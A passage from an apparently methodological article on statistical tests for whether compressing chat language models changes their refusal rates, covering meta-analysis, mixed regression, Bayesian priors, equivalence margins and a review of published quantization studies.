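In the original data, the shifts vary less than sampling noise alone would produce, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The Hartung–Knapp standard error is then 0.28 points, smaller than the conventional 0.32. This seems odd, because the correction is meant to add caution. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version that keeps the standard error from falling below the conventional one. Here, the modification raises the p-value from 0.020 to 0.030. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, consider Hartung–Knapp a suitable replacement for the standard method but recommend also reporting the conventional results as a sensitivity analysis.

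Precision weights also change the average, from −1.17 points to −0.95 in the original data, because models A and B get the most weight. When every model answered the same number of prompts, a t-test with equal weights is usually easier to defend.

### Mixed logistic regression

A mixed logistic regression uses every reply instead of one shift per model. Each row of data contains the model, the version, the prompt and the label. The regression calculates the log-odds of refusal as

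log-odds = α + a_i + c(δ + b_i) + u_ij

Here α is the average baseline and u_ij is an adjustment for model i's two replies to prompt j, which preserves the pairing. The other symbols mean the same as in the first equation for the scores, but are now in log-odds. The regression estimates δ and the variance of the random slopes b_i. It supports a population claim on the log-odds scale and can handle missing replies and different numbers of prompts.

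A test of the average effect across models needs random slopes, which allow the effect to differ between models. Suppose the true average effect is zero, the standard deviation of the effect across models (τ) is 3 points, and nine models answer 500 prompts each, with a disagreement rate of 10%. An analysis that pairs the replies but omits the slopes uses a standard error of about 0.47 points instead of the correct 1.11, and finds a significant effect about 40% of the time. With 5,000 prompts per model, the false-positive rate rises to 77%, because extra prompts shrink the analysis's standard error without reducing the uncertainty that comes from differences between models.

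Barr and colleagues compared tests for this problem on simulated psychology experiments. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models* reports that they varied the number of items, whether each item appeared in both conditions, and whether there was a true effect. They analysed each of the eight combinations with older tests and several mixed models. The mixed models generalized best when they included all the random effects that the design justified. These "maximal" models had good false-positive rates and good power, and Barr and colleagues recommended them if the software can fit them.

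The recommendation is controversial. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that protecting against false positives can reduce power. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, this loss of power can be considerable when the slopes hardly vary, and a maximal model may also be too complex for the data. To address these problems, researchers can leave out the correlations between random effects or add slopes only when they significantly improve the model. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a 2025 study of how people understand foreign accents, describes the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two main philosophies.

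The data-driven approach is risky with six models, because so few models provide little power to detect variation in the slopes. A non-significant slope variance is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are the same, and dropping the slopes because of it brings back the false positives. The complexity of maximal models is also a smaller problem here than in psychology, because a basic compression study has only one slope per model. The evaluator can keep that slope and drop its correlation with the baseline.

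A regression can give a much smaller p-value than a paired test without having greater power. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. In one comparison of factual correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, the paired test gave a p-value of 0.046 and a mixed logistic regression gave one below 0.001. The study attributes the difference to the regression's greater power. But the regression had a random intercept for each paper and no random slopes, so it did not allow the gap between the reviewers to vary across papers. Any such variation would also have made the regression's p-value too small.

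A regression that includes the slopes can still be unreliable when there are few models. Standard software often uses the multiplier 1.96, as conventional meta-analysis does. With six models, this would give a false-positive rate of about 11% even if the standard error were estimated correctly. The estimated slope variance is also often exactly zero, which makes the results the same as those of a regression without slopes. A t-test on the six shifts is therefore a good check on the regression.

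Current NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), supports mixed models for evaluations, but its confidence intervals apply to new questions for the tested language models, not to new language models. NIST applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals for the wider population of questions. NIST says that mixed models require more assumptions but also offer ways to check some of them. An evaluator making a claim about new language models has to add random slopes for the language models.

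### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown quantity. It combines the priors with the data to get updated distributions, called posteriors. In a hierarchical model, the models' shifts come from a shared distribution with average δ and standard deviation τ. The posterior for δ gives the probability that δ is negative and an interval that contains δ with 95% probability. Both are claims about the population of models, and both depend on the priors.

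The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recommends this approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's framework and software. The framework's statistical models pool information between related groups, which moves each group's estimate towards the shared average. Estimates for groups with little data move furthest. The paper recommends "mildly informative" priors and a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the priors alone and sees whether they look plausible.

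With few models, the prior on τ can determine the conclusion. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors for the variation between models' performance in two examples, with a scale of 0.1 log-odds in one and 0.5 in the other. A half-normal prior allows only positive values and makes values beyond twice its scale unlikely. Near a refusal rate of 80%, the two scales correspond to about 1.6 and 8 percentage points.

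They did not propose these priors for shifts after compression, but the altered data show what would happen if someone used them for τ. We assume equal noise in all the models and a flat prior on δ.

| Scale of the prior on τ | 95% interval for δ | Probability that δ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | −6.9 to +0.1 | 97% |
| 8 points | −9.6 to +2.7 | 89% |

The narrow prior makes large differences between models implausible, so the analysis attributes less of the scatter to τ and gives a narrower interval for δ. The wide prior gives almost the same interval as the t-test. With three models, a completely flat prior on τ would give τ an infinite expected value, so it would not be a neutral alternative for very small panels.

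The best source for the prior is published variation under the same compression method. A scale of 1.6 points might suit a mild format such as Q4_K_M, but it would fail a predictive check against Kadadekar's results for GPTQ, where one model's refusal rate changed by more than 51 points. An evaluator with few models should report the results for at least two defensible priors. If the conclusion differs between them, the data from these models are not enough to settle the question.

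Luettgau and colleagues also compare models by checking whether their posterior intervals overlap, and they treat two models as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. This equivalence rule is unsafe with little data, since a wide enough interval can contain almost any other. For a compression study, it is better to calculate the interval for the shift directly, because comparing separate intervals ignores the pairing.

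### Several metrics and compression levels

A study might measure four quantities, such as refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, truthfulness and bias, at three compression levels. That makes 12 tests. If compression had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/12, or 0.0042, for the 12 tests here. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. A sign-flip test would need at least nine models before it could pass the first step of either method.

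The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its position divided by the number of tests. It counts that p-value and all smaller ones as significant. With six models and 12 sign-flip tests, at least eight would have to reach the minimum possible p-value of 0.031 before any counted as significant.

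A joint sign-flip test is a better option for six models. The program flips the signs of all 12 of a model's shifts together, which preserves the correlations between metrics and compression levels. For each of the 64 combinations of flips, it calculates a t value for every test and records the largest, ignoring signs. The corrected p-value for an observed effect is the share of combinations whose recorded t value is at least as large as the effect's own t value, ignoring its sign. This p-value can be as low as 0.031, even though it accounts for all 12 tests.

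Dunnett's test is suitable for comparing several compression levels with the same full-precision baseline. It allows for the correlation that arises because all the comparisons use the same baseline scores. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) fitted a mixed logistic regression to language models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, then used Dunnett's test to compare each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In a compression study, the regression would still need random slopes to support a population claim.

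Demšar recommends the Friedman test for comparing more than two classifiers. In a compression study, it would rank the versions of each model and test whether the versions' average ranks differ. Follow-up tests can compare particular pairs, and *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. However, when a test uses average ranks, its result for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions can depend on which other versions the study includes. Separate Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction avoid this problem.

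The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to its primary tests. It treated secondary analyses, such as separate accuracy results for two benchmarks, as exploratory and reported their uncorrected p-values. This is reasonable if the evaluator chose the two groups beforehand and readers can tell them apart.

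In a reanalysis of published MMLU scores for nine language models, Chandrahas was interested only in the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but corrected for all 36 pairs because the program had tested them all. Three of the eight gaps were not significant. Similarly, a compression study that tests six models separately and highlights the worst needs to correct for all six tests. Model E's p-value of 0.023 in the original data is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so it is not significant after Holm's correction.

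Testing in a fixed order avoids splitting the 5% between tests. The evaluator might choose refusals of harmful requests as the main outcome and test the strongest compression first. If the result is significant, the next level is also tested at the full 5%, and testing stops at the first non-significant result. But if an earlier test is not significant, a real effect later in the order goes untested.

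Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical Bayesian model needs no correction because it estimates all the parameters together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when an evaluation can end early, similarly pools the results from several settings in a hierarchical model instead of correcting each one. Pooling reduces the number of exaggerated estimates by moving extreme results towards the average. How far they move depends on the estimated variance, which depends on the prior when there are few groups. Pooling also does not protect against metrics that the evaluator tried and left out of the model.

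### Which test to use

The table assumes that both versions of each model answered the same prompts.

| Situation | Main test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Exact McNemar test | Covers only that model and needs at least six changed labels for significance at 5% |
| Fixed set of models with separate prompts | McNemar test on pooled counts, or Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel with each pair of replies as a stratum | Ignores differences between models' shifts |
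| Fixed set of models with shared prompts | Bootstrap that keeps all models' results for a prompt together | Unreliable with fewer than about 100 prompts |
| Population claim from three to five models | Paired t-test | Depends on normality, which the evaluator cannot check |
| Population claim from six or more models, about the average shift | Paired t-test, with a sign-flip test as a check | One extreme model can hide an effect |
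| Population claim from six or more models, about a general tendency | Sign-flip or Wilcoxon test | Does not show the size of the average shift, and with six models all shifts must have the same sign |
| Shifts with very different precision | Meta-analysis with the Hartung–Knapp correction | Too many false positives with about five or fewer models of very unequal precision |
| Many models with a record of every reply | Mixed logistic regression with a random slope for each model | Standard software gives p-values that are too small when models are few |
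| Few models and good outside evidence about τ | Hierarchical Bayesian model with at least two priors | The prior on τ can decide the result |
| Several metrics or compression levels | Holm's method, a joint sign-flip test or a fixed order of testing | Holm's method with separate sign-flip tests may need more models than the study has |

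## Reading the result

Suppose an evaluator has run a paired t-test on nine models that each answered 500 prompts. As in the earlier examples, the disagreement rate is 10% and τ is 3 points. The average shift is −0.5 points with a standard error of 1.106, and the p-value is 0.66. This result does not show that compression had no effect on refusals. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test.

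A non-significant average can mean that refusals hardly changed, or that they changed by an amount the design could not detect. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart. Here it runs from −3.05 to +2.05 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of 3 points, a gain of 2 or no change. An interval from −0.4 to +0.3 would have justified saying that the average barely changed, whereas one from −12 to +11 would have been too wide to be of much use.

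### Power after the fact

Some statistical software also reports "observed power", which is the power the test would have if the true effect equaled the observed effect. In the example it is about 7%. An evaluator might say that the study found nothing because its power was low.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this explanation adds no information, because observed power is just the p-value on another scale. In a two-sided test with many observations, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, 0.20 to 25% and 0.50 to 10%. Every clearly non-significant result therefore has low observed power, regardless of the study's quality.

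They also object to treating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as an upper limit on the true effect. The nine-model design has an MDE of 3.5 points, but a non-significant result does not necessarily rule out a loss that large. For example, an observed average of −2.4 points would not be significant, yet its interval would run from −4.9 to +0.1, which easily includes a loss of 3.5 points. The MDE is useful for judging a design, but once the data are in, the interval is the better guide to which effects remain plausible.

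Using power as evidence for "no effect" can reverse the ranking of two studies. Suppose the average loss is 2 points in two large studies, with a standard error of 1.1 in the first and 2.2 in the second. The MDE is about 3.1 points in the first and 6.2 in the second, so by this reasoning the first study gives stronger evidence of no effect. But the p-value is 0.07 in the first and 0.36 in the second, so the first study gives stronger evidence of a loss. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

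A power calculation done after the data are collected can be useful, and the source of its assumed effect matters more than its timing. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating calculations before a study as always desirable and later ones as always suspect. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis (“power calculations”)* (2017), a blog post by a statistician, gives the example of a small experiment with an estimate of 42 and a standard error of 20. It advises against assuming a true effect of 42, or even 22, but supports a later calculation that uses a realistic effect from other evidence.

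### Significant results from weak designs

That kind of calculation is most useful when a small study has found a significant effect. A noisy estimate is significant only if it is large, so a weak design that detects a small effect will exaggerate it. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors that a significant result can contain: a Type S error, where the estimate has the wrong sign, and a Type M error, where it has the wrong magnitude. The average size of a Type M error is given by the exaggeration ratio, which is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

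At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and a wrong sign is almost impossible. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

Suppose compression lowers refusals by 2 points. An evaluator who tests one model on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3.2 points and about 10% power. An estimate must be at least 6.2 points from zero to be significant, so significant estimates would average about 7.6 points, nearly four times the true drop, and about one in twenty of them would show a rise in refusals. The nine-model study has 36% power to detect a 2-point drop, and its significant estimates would average about 3 points, 1.5 times the true value.

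Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a published finding that the most attractive parents had more daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-born children, compared with 48% for other parents, and the 8-point difference had a p-value of 0.015. Gelman and Carlin expected a true difference well below 1 point, based on other research on sex ratios. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from that design would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would overestimate the difference by a factor of 8 on average. Even the survey's 2,972 respondents were too few to measure such a small effect reliably.

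For compression, the outside evidence could be published shifts under the same method. Kadadekar found no change above 2.73 points in six models under Q4_K_M. If someone reports a significant 8-point loss from testing one new model in that format on 100 prompts, exaggeration is a serious possibility. But the model may really be different, and a run with more prompts would help settle the question.

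### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An ordinary test can't show that an effect is absent, however many models the evaluator adds. To show that the average effect is smaller than a stated margin, the evaluator can use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the effect is at least that large and checks whether the data give enough evidence to reject it.

The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of Δ points either way, it tests two hypotheses:

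- H₀₁: δ ≤ −Δ, an unacceptable loss
- H₀₂: δ ≥ +Δ, an unacceptable gain

For an observed average shift of d̄, the test statistics are

t_L = (d̄ + Δ)/SE and t_U = (d̄ − Δ)/SE

The evaluator declares equivalence if t_L is above the one-sided 5% threshold and t_U is below the negative of that threshold. For nine models, the threshold is 1.86. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% in one tail. The two tests together have an error rate of at most 5% because the true effect cannot be both below −Δ and above +Δ.

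A non-inferiority test uses only the first hypothesis, so it ignores gains.

In the nine-model example, suppose the evaluator chose a margin of 3 points beforehand. Then t_L is 2.26 and t_U is −3.16, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.007. The 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +1.6. The average passes the non-inferiority test because the one-sided 95% limit of −2.6 is above −3. It also passes the equivalence test.

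Even if compression changes nothing on average, this design with nine models has about an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 3 points and about a 60% chance of showing equivalence, which requires both tests to succeed. Raising the chance of showing equivalence to 80% would take about 12 models. Planning for a true effect of exactly zero is optimistic, because if compression costs 1 point on average, the chance of showing non-inferiority with nine models falls to about 50%, even though a 1-point loss is well within the margin.

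Medical regulators use a stricter rule. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), uses the two-sided 95% interval, which limits the error to 2.5% in each direction. The example narrowly fails under that rule because −3.05 is beyond the margin. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chose it before seeing the data.

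Lakens points out that an equivalence test and an ordinary test have four possible combined outcomes. The table shows invented results for nine models, with a margin of 3 points.

| Average shift (SE) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (1.1) | −2.6 to +1.6 | −3.05 to +2.05 | No detected change, and any change is within the margin |
| −1.0 (0.4) | −1.7 to −0.3 | −1.9 to −0.1 | A real loss, but within the margin |
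| −2.0 (1.1) | −4.1 to +0.1 | −4.5 to +0.5 | Inconclusive |
| −4.0 (1.1) | −6.1 to −1.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 | A real loss, possibly beyond the margin |

The third result is the one evaluators are most likely to report as "no significant change". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a comparison of heart rates in two small groups has a p-value of 0.28. With a margin of 3 beats per minute, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

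Kaya's study of 4-bit models produced both a conclusive and an inconclusive result from the same experiment. Kaya started each model's reply with the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content. The equivalence margin was 5 points either way. For Llama-3.2-3B, the AI judge's labels gave a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which establishes equivalence. Human labels on a sample of the replies gave almost the same average, +0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so they neither established equivalence nor showed a shift.

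### Choosing the margin

The result depends on the margin as much as on the data, so the reasons for choosing that margin need to be public. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest effect that would change a practice or decision. The operator who could accept only 500 more harmful answers a month would need a margin of 1 point, and nine models would be far too few to test for it.

When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes sense for a psychologist who wants to state plainly what a study could rule out, but it is a bad rule for safety because it gives weak studies wide margins. With three models and 500 prompts each, the minimum detectable effect is about 10 points, so an evaluator could declare compression harmless without ruling out a 9-point loss. The European Medicines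 Agency rejects "an arbitrary achievable margin" and asks researchers to admit when no feasible trial could meet the expected standard. Someone with three models should follow that advice and report the interval.

The agency's draft also warns against widening the margin at the planning stage because of the new treatment's expected advantages in other areas. A compressed model is cheaper to run, which may well justify a small drop in refusals. But it is better to test against the ordinary margin and weigh the savings separately, so that readers who value them differently can still use the test.

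A 3-point loss also more than doubles the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse if it starts at 2%, but raises that share by less than a tenth if it starts at 40%. When a panel includes both kinds of model, the evaluator might add a second margin, on the odds scale, for models with refusal rates near 100%.

Sloppy measurement is more dangerous in equivalence tests than in ordinary ones, because it makes two treatments look more alike and so raises the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent. Drug regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. In a compression study, blatant prompts or an inaccurate judge can reduce assay sensitivity.

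The draft guideline considers the best design scientifically to be a three-arm trial, which adds a placebo so that researchers can check whether the trial detects the older drug's known benefit. An evaluator can similarly add a copy of the model that other tests have already shown to refuse less. If the prompts and judge fail to detect the drop in refusals, a finding of equivalence for the 4-bit copy means little. Adding this copy requires only more computation and doesn't put patients at risk, as a placebo can.

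### How much the models differ

A test of the average says nothing about whether individual models are close to it. Cochran's Q measures whether the shifts vary more than sampling noise would explain. If y_i is model i's measured shift and v_i its noise variance, then

Q = Σ(y_i − ȳ)²/v_i

where ȳ is the average of the shifts weighted by 1/v_i. If all the models have the same true shift, Q follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, so it should be close to M − 1. For nine models, a value above 15.5 is significant at the 5% level. (Kaya uses a different test with the same name, which compares yes-or-no results from several versions of one model.)

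I² converts Q to a percentage:

I² = (Q − (M − 1))/Q

with negative values set to zero. It estimates what share of the variance in the measured shifts comes from real differences between models. In the example, the noise variance is 2 squared points and τ² is 9. Q would typically be about 44, which gives an I² of 82%.

I² is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between models rather than noise, so it depends on the number of prompts. Using more prompts reduces the noise and raises I², even though the models differ as much as before. Someone who wants to know how large the differences are needs a result in percentage points.

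A prediction interval gives this. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, describe a 95% prediction interval as one that, on average over repeated studies, covers 95% of the distribution of true effects. In a compression study, it is a range for the true shift of a new model from the same class. A common formula is

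δ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where δ̂ is the estimated average and τ̂ the estimated standard deviation of the true shifts. In the example, the square root is 3.2 points. With a t value of 2.31, the interval runs from −7.9 to +6.9.

The results from the nine models therefore support an average loss within 3 points, but the next model could still lose almost 8. If true shifts follow a normal distribution with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, about one model in five loses more than 3 points. A headline calling 4-bit compression "non-inferior" would be correct about the average but would mislead anyone running one of those models.

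The table shows what happens when only the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts per model | Typical Q | I² | Chance that Q is significant | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 47% | 42% | −8.2 to +7.2 |
| 500 | 44 | 82% | 95% | −7.9 to +6.9 |
| 5,000 | 368 | 98% | over 99% | −7.8 to +6.8 |

I² doubles while the prediction interval hardly changes. Adding models would not narrow the interval much either. With 100 models, it would still run from −6.5 to +5.5 because the models really differ.

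A non-significant Q is weak evidence that the models respond alike, as the fourth column shows. With 100 prompts per model, the test misses a τ of 3 points more often than it detects it. With five models instead of nine, its power is only 29%. Concluding from a non-significant Q that the effect was consistent across models is the same mistake as concluding from a non-significant average that there was no effect.

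#### Which multiplier to use

Statisticians disagree about how many degrees of freedom to use for the t value in the prediction interval. The version above uses M − 1. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for these intervals, gives the widely used formula of Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter with M − 2. For nine models, using M − 2 changes the interval only slightly, giving −8.1 to +7.1. For four models, it raises the t value from 3.18 to 4.30, so a report should state which convention it used.

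Neither choice fully solves the problem with small panels, where the formula treats a rough estimate of τ almost as if it were known. According to *pimeta*, the Higgins formula was accurate in simulations with more than 25 studies and an I² of at least 42%, but most meta-analyses have fewer than 20. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that the Higgins formula's intervals could be much too narrow in realistic conditions. It proposes a method that allows for the uncertainty in τ and performed well even with three studies. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) proposes another, whose 95% intervals usually had the right coverage with more than three studies.

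*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of intervals with a Hartung–Knapp correction. These intervals can have better coverage, but they are still approximations that depend on how the analyst estimates τ and chooses the degrees of freedom. With nine models, it would be sensible to treat the width of the interval from −7.9 to +6.9 as a minimum.

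The interval also depends on the shifts being roughly normally distributed across models. If most models barely respond and a few lose 20 points, a normal distribution fits badly, and the interval can include large gains that no model shows while excluding the largest losses. A small plot of all nine shifts with their standard errors would show this.

A tenth model's measured shift is more likely to fall outside the interval than its true shift, because measurement adds noise. With 500 prompts, the range for the measured shift widens to about −8.6 to +7.6.

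### Shift against baseline

When shifts differ, an evaluator may plot each model's shift against its baseline to see which models lose the most, and find that those with the highest baseline refusal rates lost more. Part of that pattern can be an artefact, because the shift is the score after compression minus the baseline, so the baseline appears on both axes. If a model happens to refuse a few extra prompts in the first round, its baseline is too high and its shift is too low.

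Suppose true shifts have nothing to do with true baselines. The noise still produces a negative covariance between the measured baseline and the measured shift. If the noise is about equally large in both rounds, this covariance is

−σ_D²/(2n)

With a disagreement rate of 10% and 100 prompts, noise adds a covariance of −5 squared points between baseline and change. Its effect on the correlation depends on how widely the baselines vary. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, the false correlation is at most about −0.08, which is negligible. If every model refuses around 80% of prompts and the true baselines have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it can reach −0.32. Using different prompts in the two rounds would make the false correlation stronger, because less of the noise would cancel.

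Splitting the prompts removes this bias. The evaluator randomly divides the list into two halves, measures each model's baseline on the first half, and uses both versions to measure its shift on the second. An accidental refusal in the first half then affects only the baseline. Different wordings of the same request should stay in the same half, or the noise in the two halves will still be related. The evaluator can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every prompt contributes to both measurements.

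Splitting the prompts makes each measurement noisier, because it uses only half of them. This kind of noise pulls a real correlation towards zero but does not create a false one. Splitting also does not remove ceiling effects or make up for having few models.

The same bias can enter through the choice of models. If a developer screens 30 models on a list of prompts and keeps the nine with the highest refusal rates, some of the nine will have ranked that high partly by chance. If the replies vary from run to run, those models' rates will tend to fall in the next round even without compression. Measuring the baseline again on new prompts after the selection avoids mistaking that fall for an effect of compression.

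### The average, each model or the worst case

Individual models may lose much more than the average, so whether a small average loss is acceptable depends on the decision being made. A researcher comparing two compression methods has good reason to use the average, because it shows which method reduces refusals more across a whole class of models and is more precise than any single model's shift. For an organization that spreads its traffic across hundreds of models, the overall effect is also close to an average. Gains in one model then offset losses in another, provided that an extra answer does about the same harm in every model.

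If a company ships only one model, gains in other models don't offset a loss in its own. It needs to know how its own compressed model changed, and an average over nine others is only indirect evidence. Kaya found that 4-bit copies shifted in opposite directions and concluded that each build has to be compared with its original. Kadadekar similarly warns that a pooled summary can look reassuring while one model family gets less safe.

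The other models can still help to interpret a single result. van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, explain how to estimate each study's true effect by moving its measured value towards the average. The new estimate for model i is

δ̂ + (y_i − δ̂) × τ²/(τ² + v_i)

If a model in the example has a measured shift of −7 points on 500 prompts, the adjusted estimate is −5.8. On 100 prompts it is −3.6, because more of the measured loss is probably noise. In simulations, the intervals around these estimates contained the true value much too rarely when the variance between studies was small but not negligible. A company unsure about a model would do better to collect more prompts than to rely on this adjustment.

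Testing each model separately takes more prompts. At a disagreement rate of 10%, testing one model takes about 690 prompts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 3 points if nothing changed. An evaluator can claim that all nine models are non-inferior only if each one passes its own test. This claim requires no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure rules it out, but naming the models that lost refusals does require one. With 690 prompts per model and independent results, the chance that all nine pass is only 0.8⁹, or 13%. Raising it to 80% takes about 1,450 prompts per model.

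The worst model matters most when an attacker can choose which model to use, because the other eight then offer no protection. It also matters when a single failure would do more harm than any number of small gains could offset.

The worst measured shift, though, tends to exaggerate the worst true loss. If all nine models lose 0.5 points, noise alone will make the lowest measured shift about −2.6 on average with 500 prompts each, and −5.2 with 100. Adding models lowers it further, so a method tested on 30 models will tend to look worse than one tested on five. A single broken file can also determine the result. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B from every analysis because the compression had plainly failed, and its refusal rate would have been little evidence about GPTQ in general. Retesting the worst model on new prompts shows whether its loss is real or due to noise.

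The worst result in a panel also doesn't limit how badly models outside it can do. If the nine models are a random sample and noise is small, a tenth model from the same class has a 1 in 10 chance of doing worse than all of them. An evaluator would need to test 59 randomly chosen models to say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the class does worse than the worst one tested. A company with a single model to release can test that model far more cheaply.

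## What safety evaluations of compressed models can show

Different published tests of compressed chat models have found fewer refusals, more refusals or almost no change. Some of these studies cover dozens of compressed builds and millions of replies, but each of the five examined most closely here started from only three to eleven original models. That small number limits what each study could detect about models in general.

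### Three models and an 8-bit comparison

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the forced start, the models were given 562 harmful requests and had to continue each reply from a supplied compliant opening of eight tokens. In the free start, they wrote their own openings to 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals. An AI judge decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. In the table, a positive change in compliance means that the 4-bit copy complied more often.

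| Change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were significant after correction for multiple tests. They have opposite signs and come from different models.

The forced-start shifts average +1.5 points across the three models. Kaya tested them by pooling the changed labels. Only the original complied on 112 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 138 (p = 0.11). This tests a fixed-set claim, which covers only these three models. The test was fairly sensitive, with 80% power to detect an average shift of 2.6 points, because the standard error was about 0.9 points. For a population claim, which covers models beyond these three, the 95% interval runs from −8.7 to +11.8 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points.

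Kaya concludes from the pooled result that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5-3B. Showing that requires a test of the differences between the models, because a non-significant average is not enough. Cochran's Q for the three shifts is about 13.5 (p about 0.001), compared with about 2 expected from noise alone, so the models did respond differently.

The models' shifts varied even more in the free start. The average shift was −2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −20.5 to +14.6. The shifts had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Sampling noise explains little of this spread, since each shift had a standard error of only about 2 points. With this much spread, a test on three models has a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 22 points. Detecting an average shift of 3 points would take roughly 45 models with 400 prompts each, or about 42 with unlimited prompts.

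The figure of 45 is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation calculated from three models. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 3.7 to 44 points. A study would need no more than 14 models if the true value were 3.7 points, but more than 1,500 if it were 44.

The free-start experiment also shows that a first estimate can be too large. Kaya initially ran it on 200 other prompts, where the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 14.5 points less often and the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often (p = 0.0002). On the 400 new prompts, the shifts shrank to −10.3 and +3.8 points, and the shift for Qwen3-4B was no longer significant after correction.

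Kaya also made an 8-bit copy of each model as a null comparison, a change that should have no net effect. The 8-bit copies assign almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals. In the forced start, their shifts average −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to +2.2. The shifts vary no more than sampling noise would produce, whereas the variance of the 4-bit shifts is more than six times what noise would produce.

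This comparison makes the 4-bit results more credible, because the same prompts, software and judge produced no large shift when the compression was mild. It does not prove that 8-bit copies are harmless, because the MDE for a single 8-bit copy was between 2.0 and 3.8 points. A different 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, made with llama.cpp, complied 2.8 points less often than its original in the free start. The p-value was 0.027 before correction and 0.11 after.

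### How often labels change

A sample-size calculation can use Kaya's counts of changed labels instead of assumed disagreement rates. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts needed to detect a 2-point shift in one model with 80% power.

| Comparison | Disagreement rate | Prompts to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 3.0–10.1% | 590–1,980 |
| Original and default 4-bit copy | 8.0–18.5% | 1,570–3,630 |
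| Original and Q4_K_M copy | 11.5–15.8% | 2,260–3,100 |
| Two runs of the original with random sampling | 15.1–18.9% | 2,960–3,710 |
| Original and 4-bit copy with random sampling | 18.1–19.4% | 3,550–3,810 |

In the first three comparisons, the models always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling played no part.

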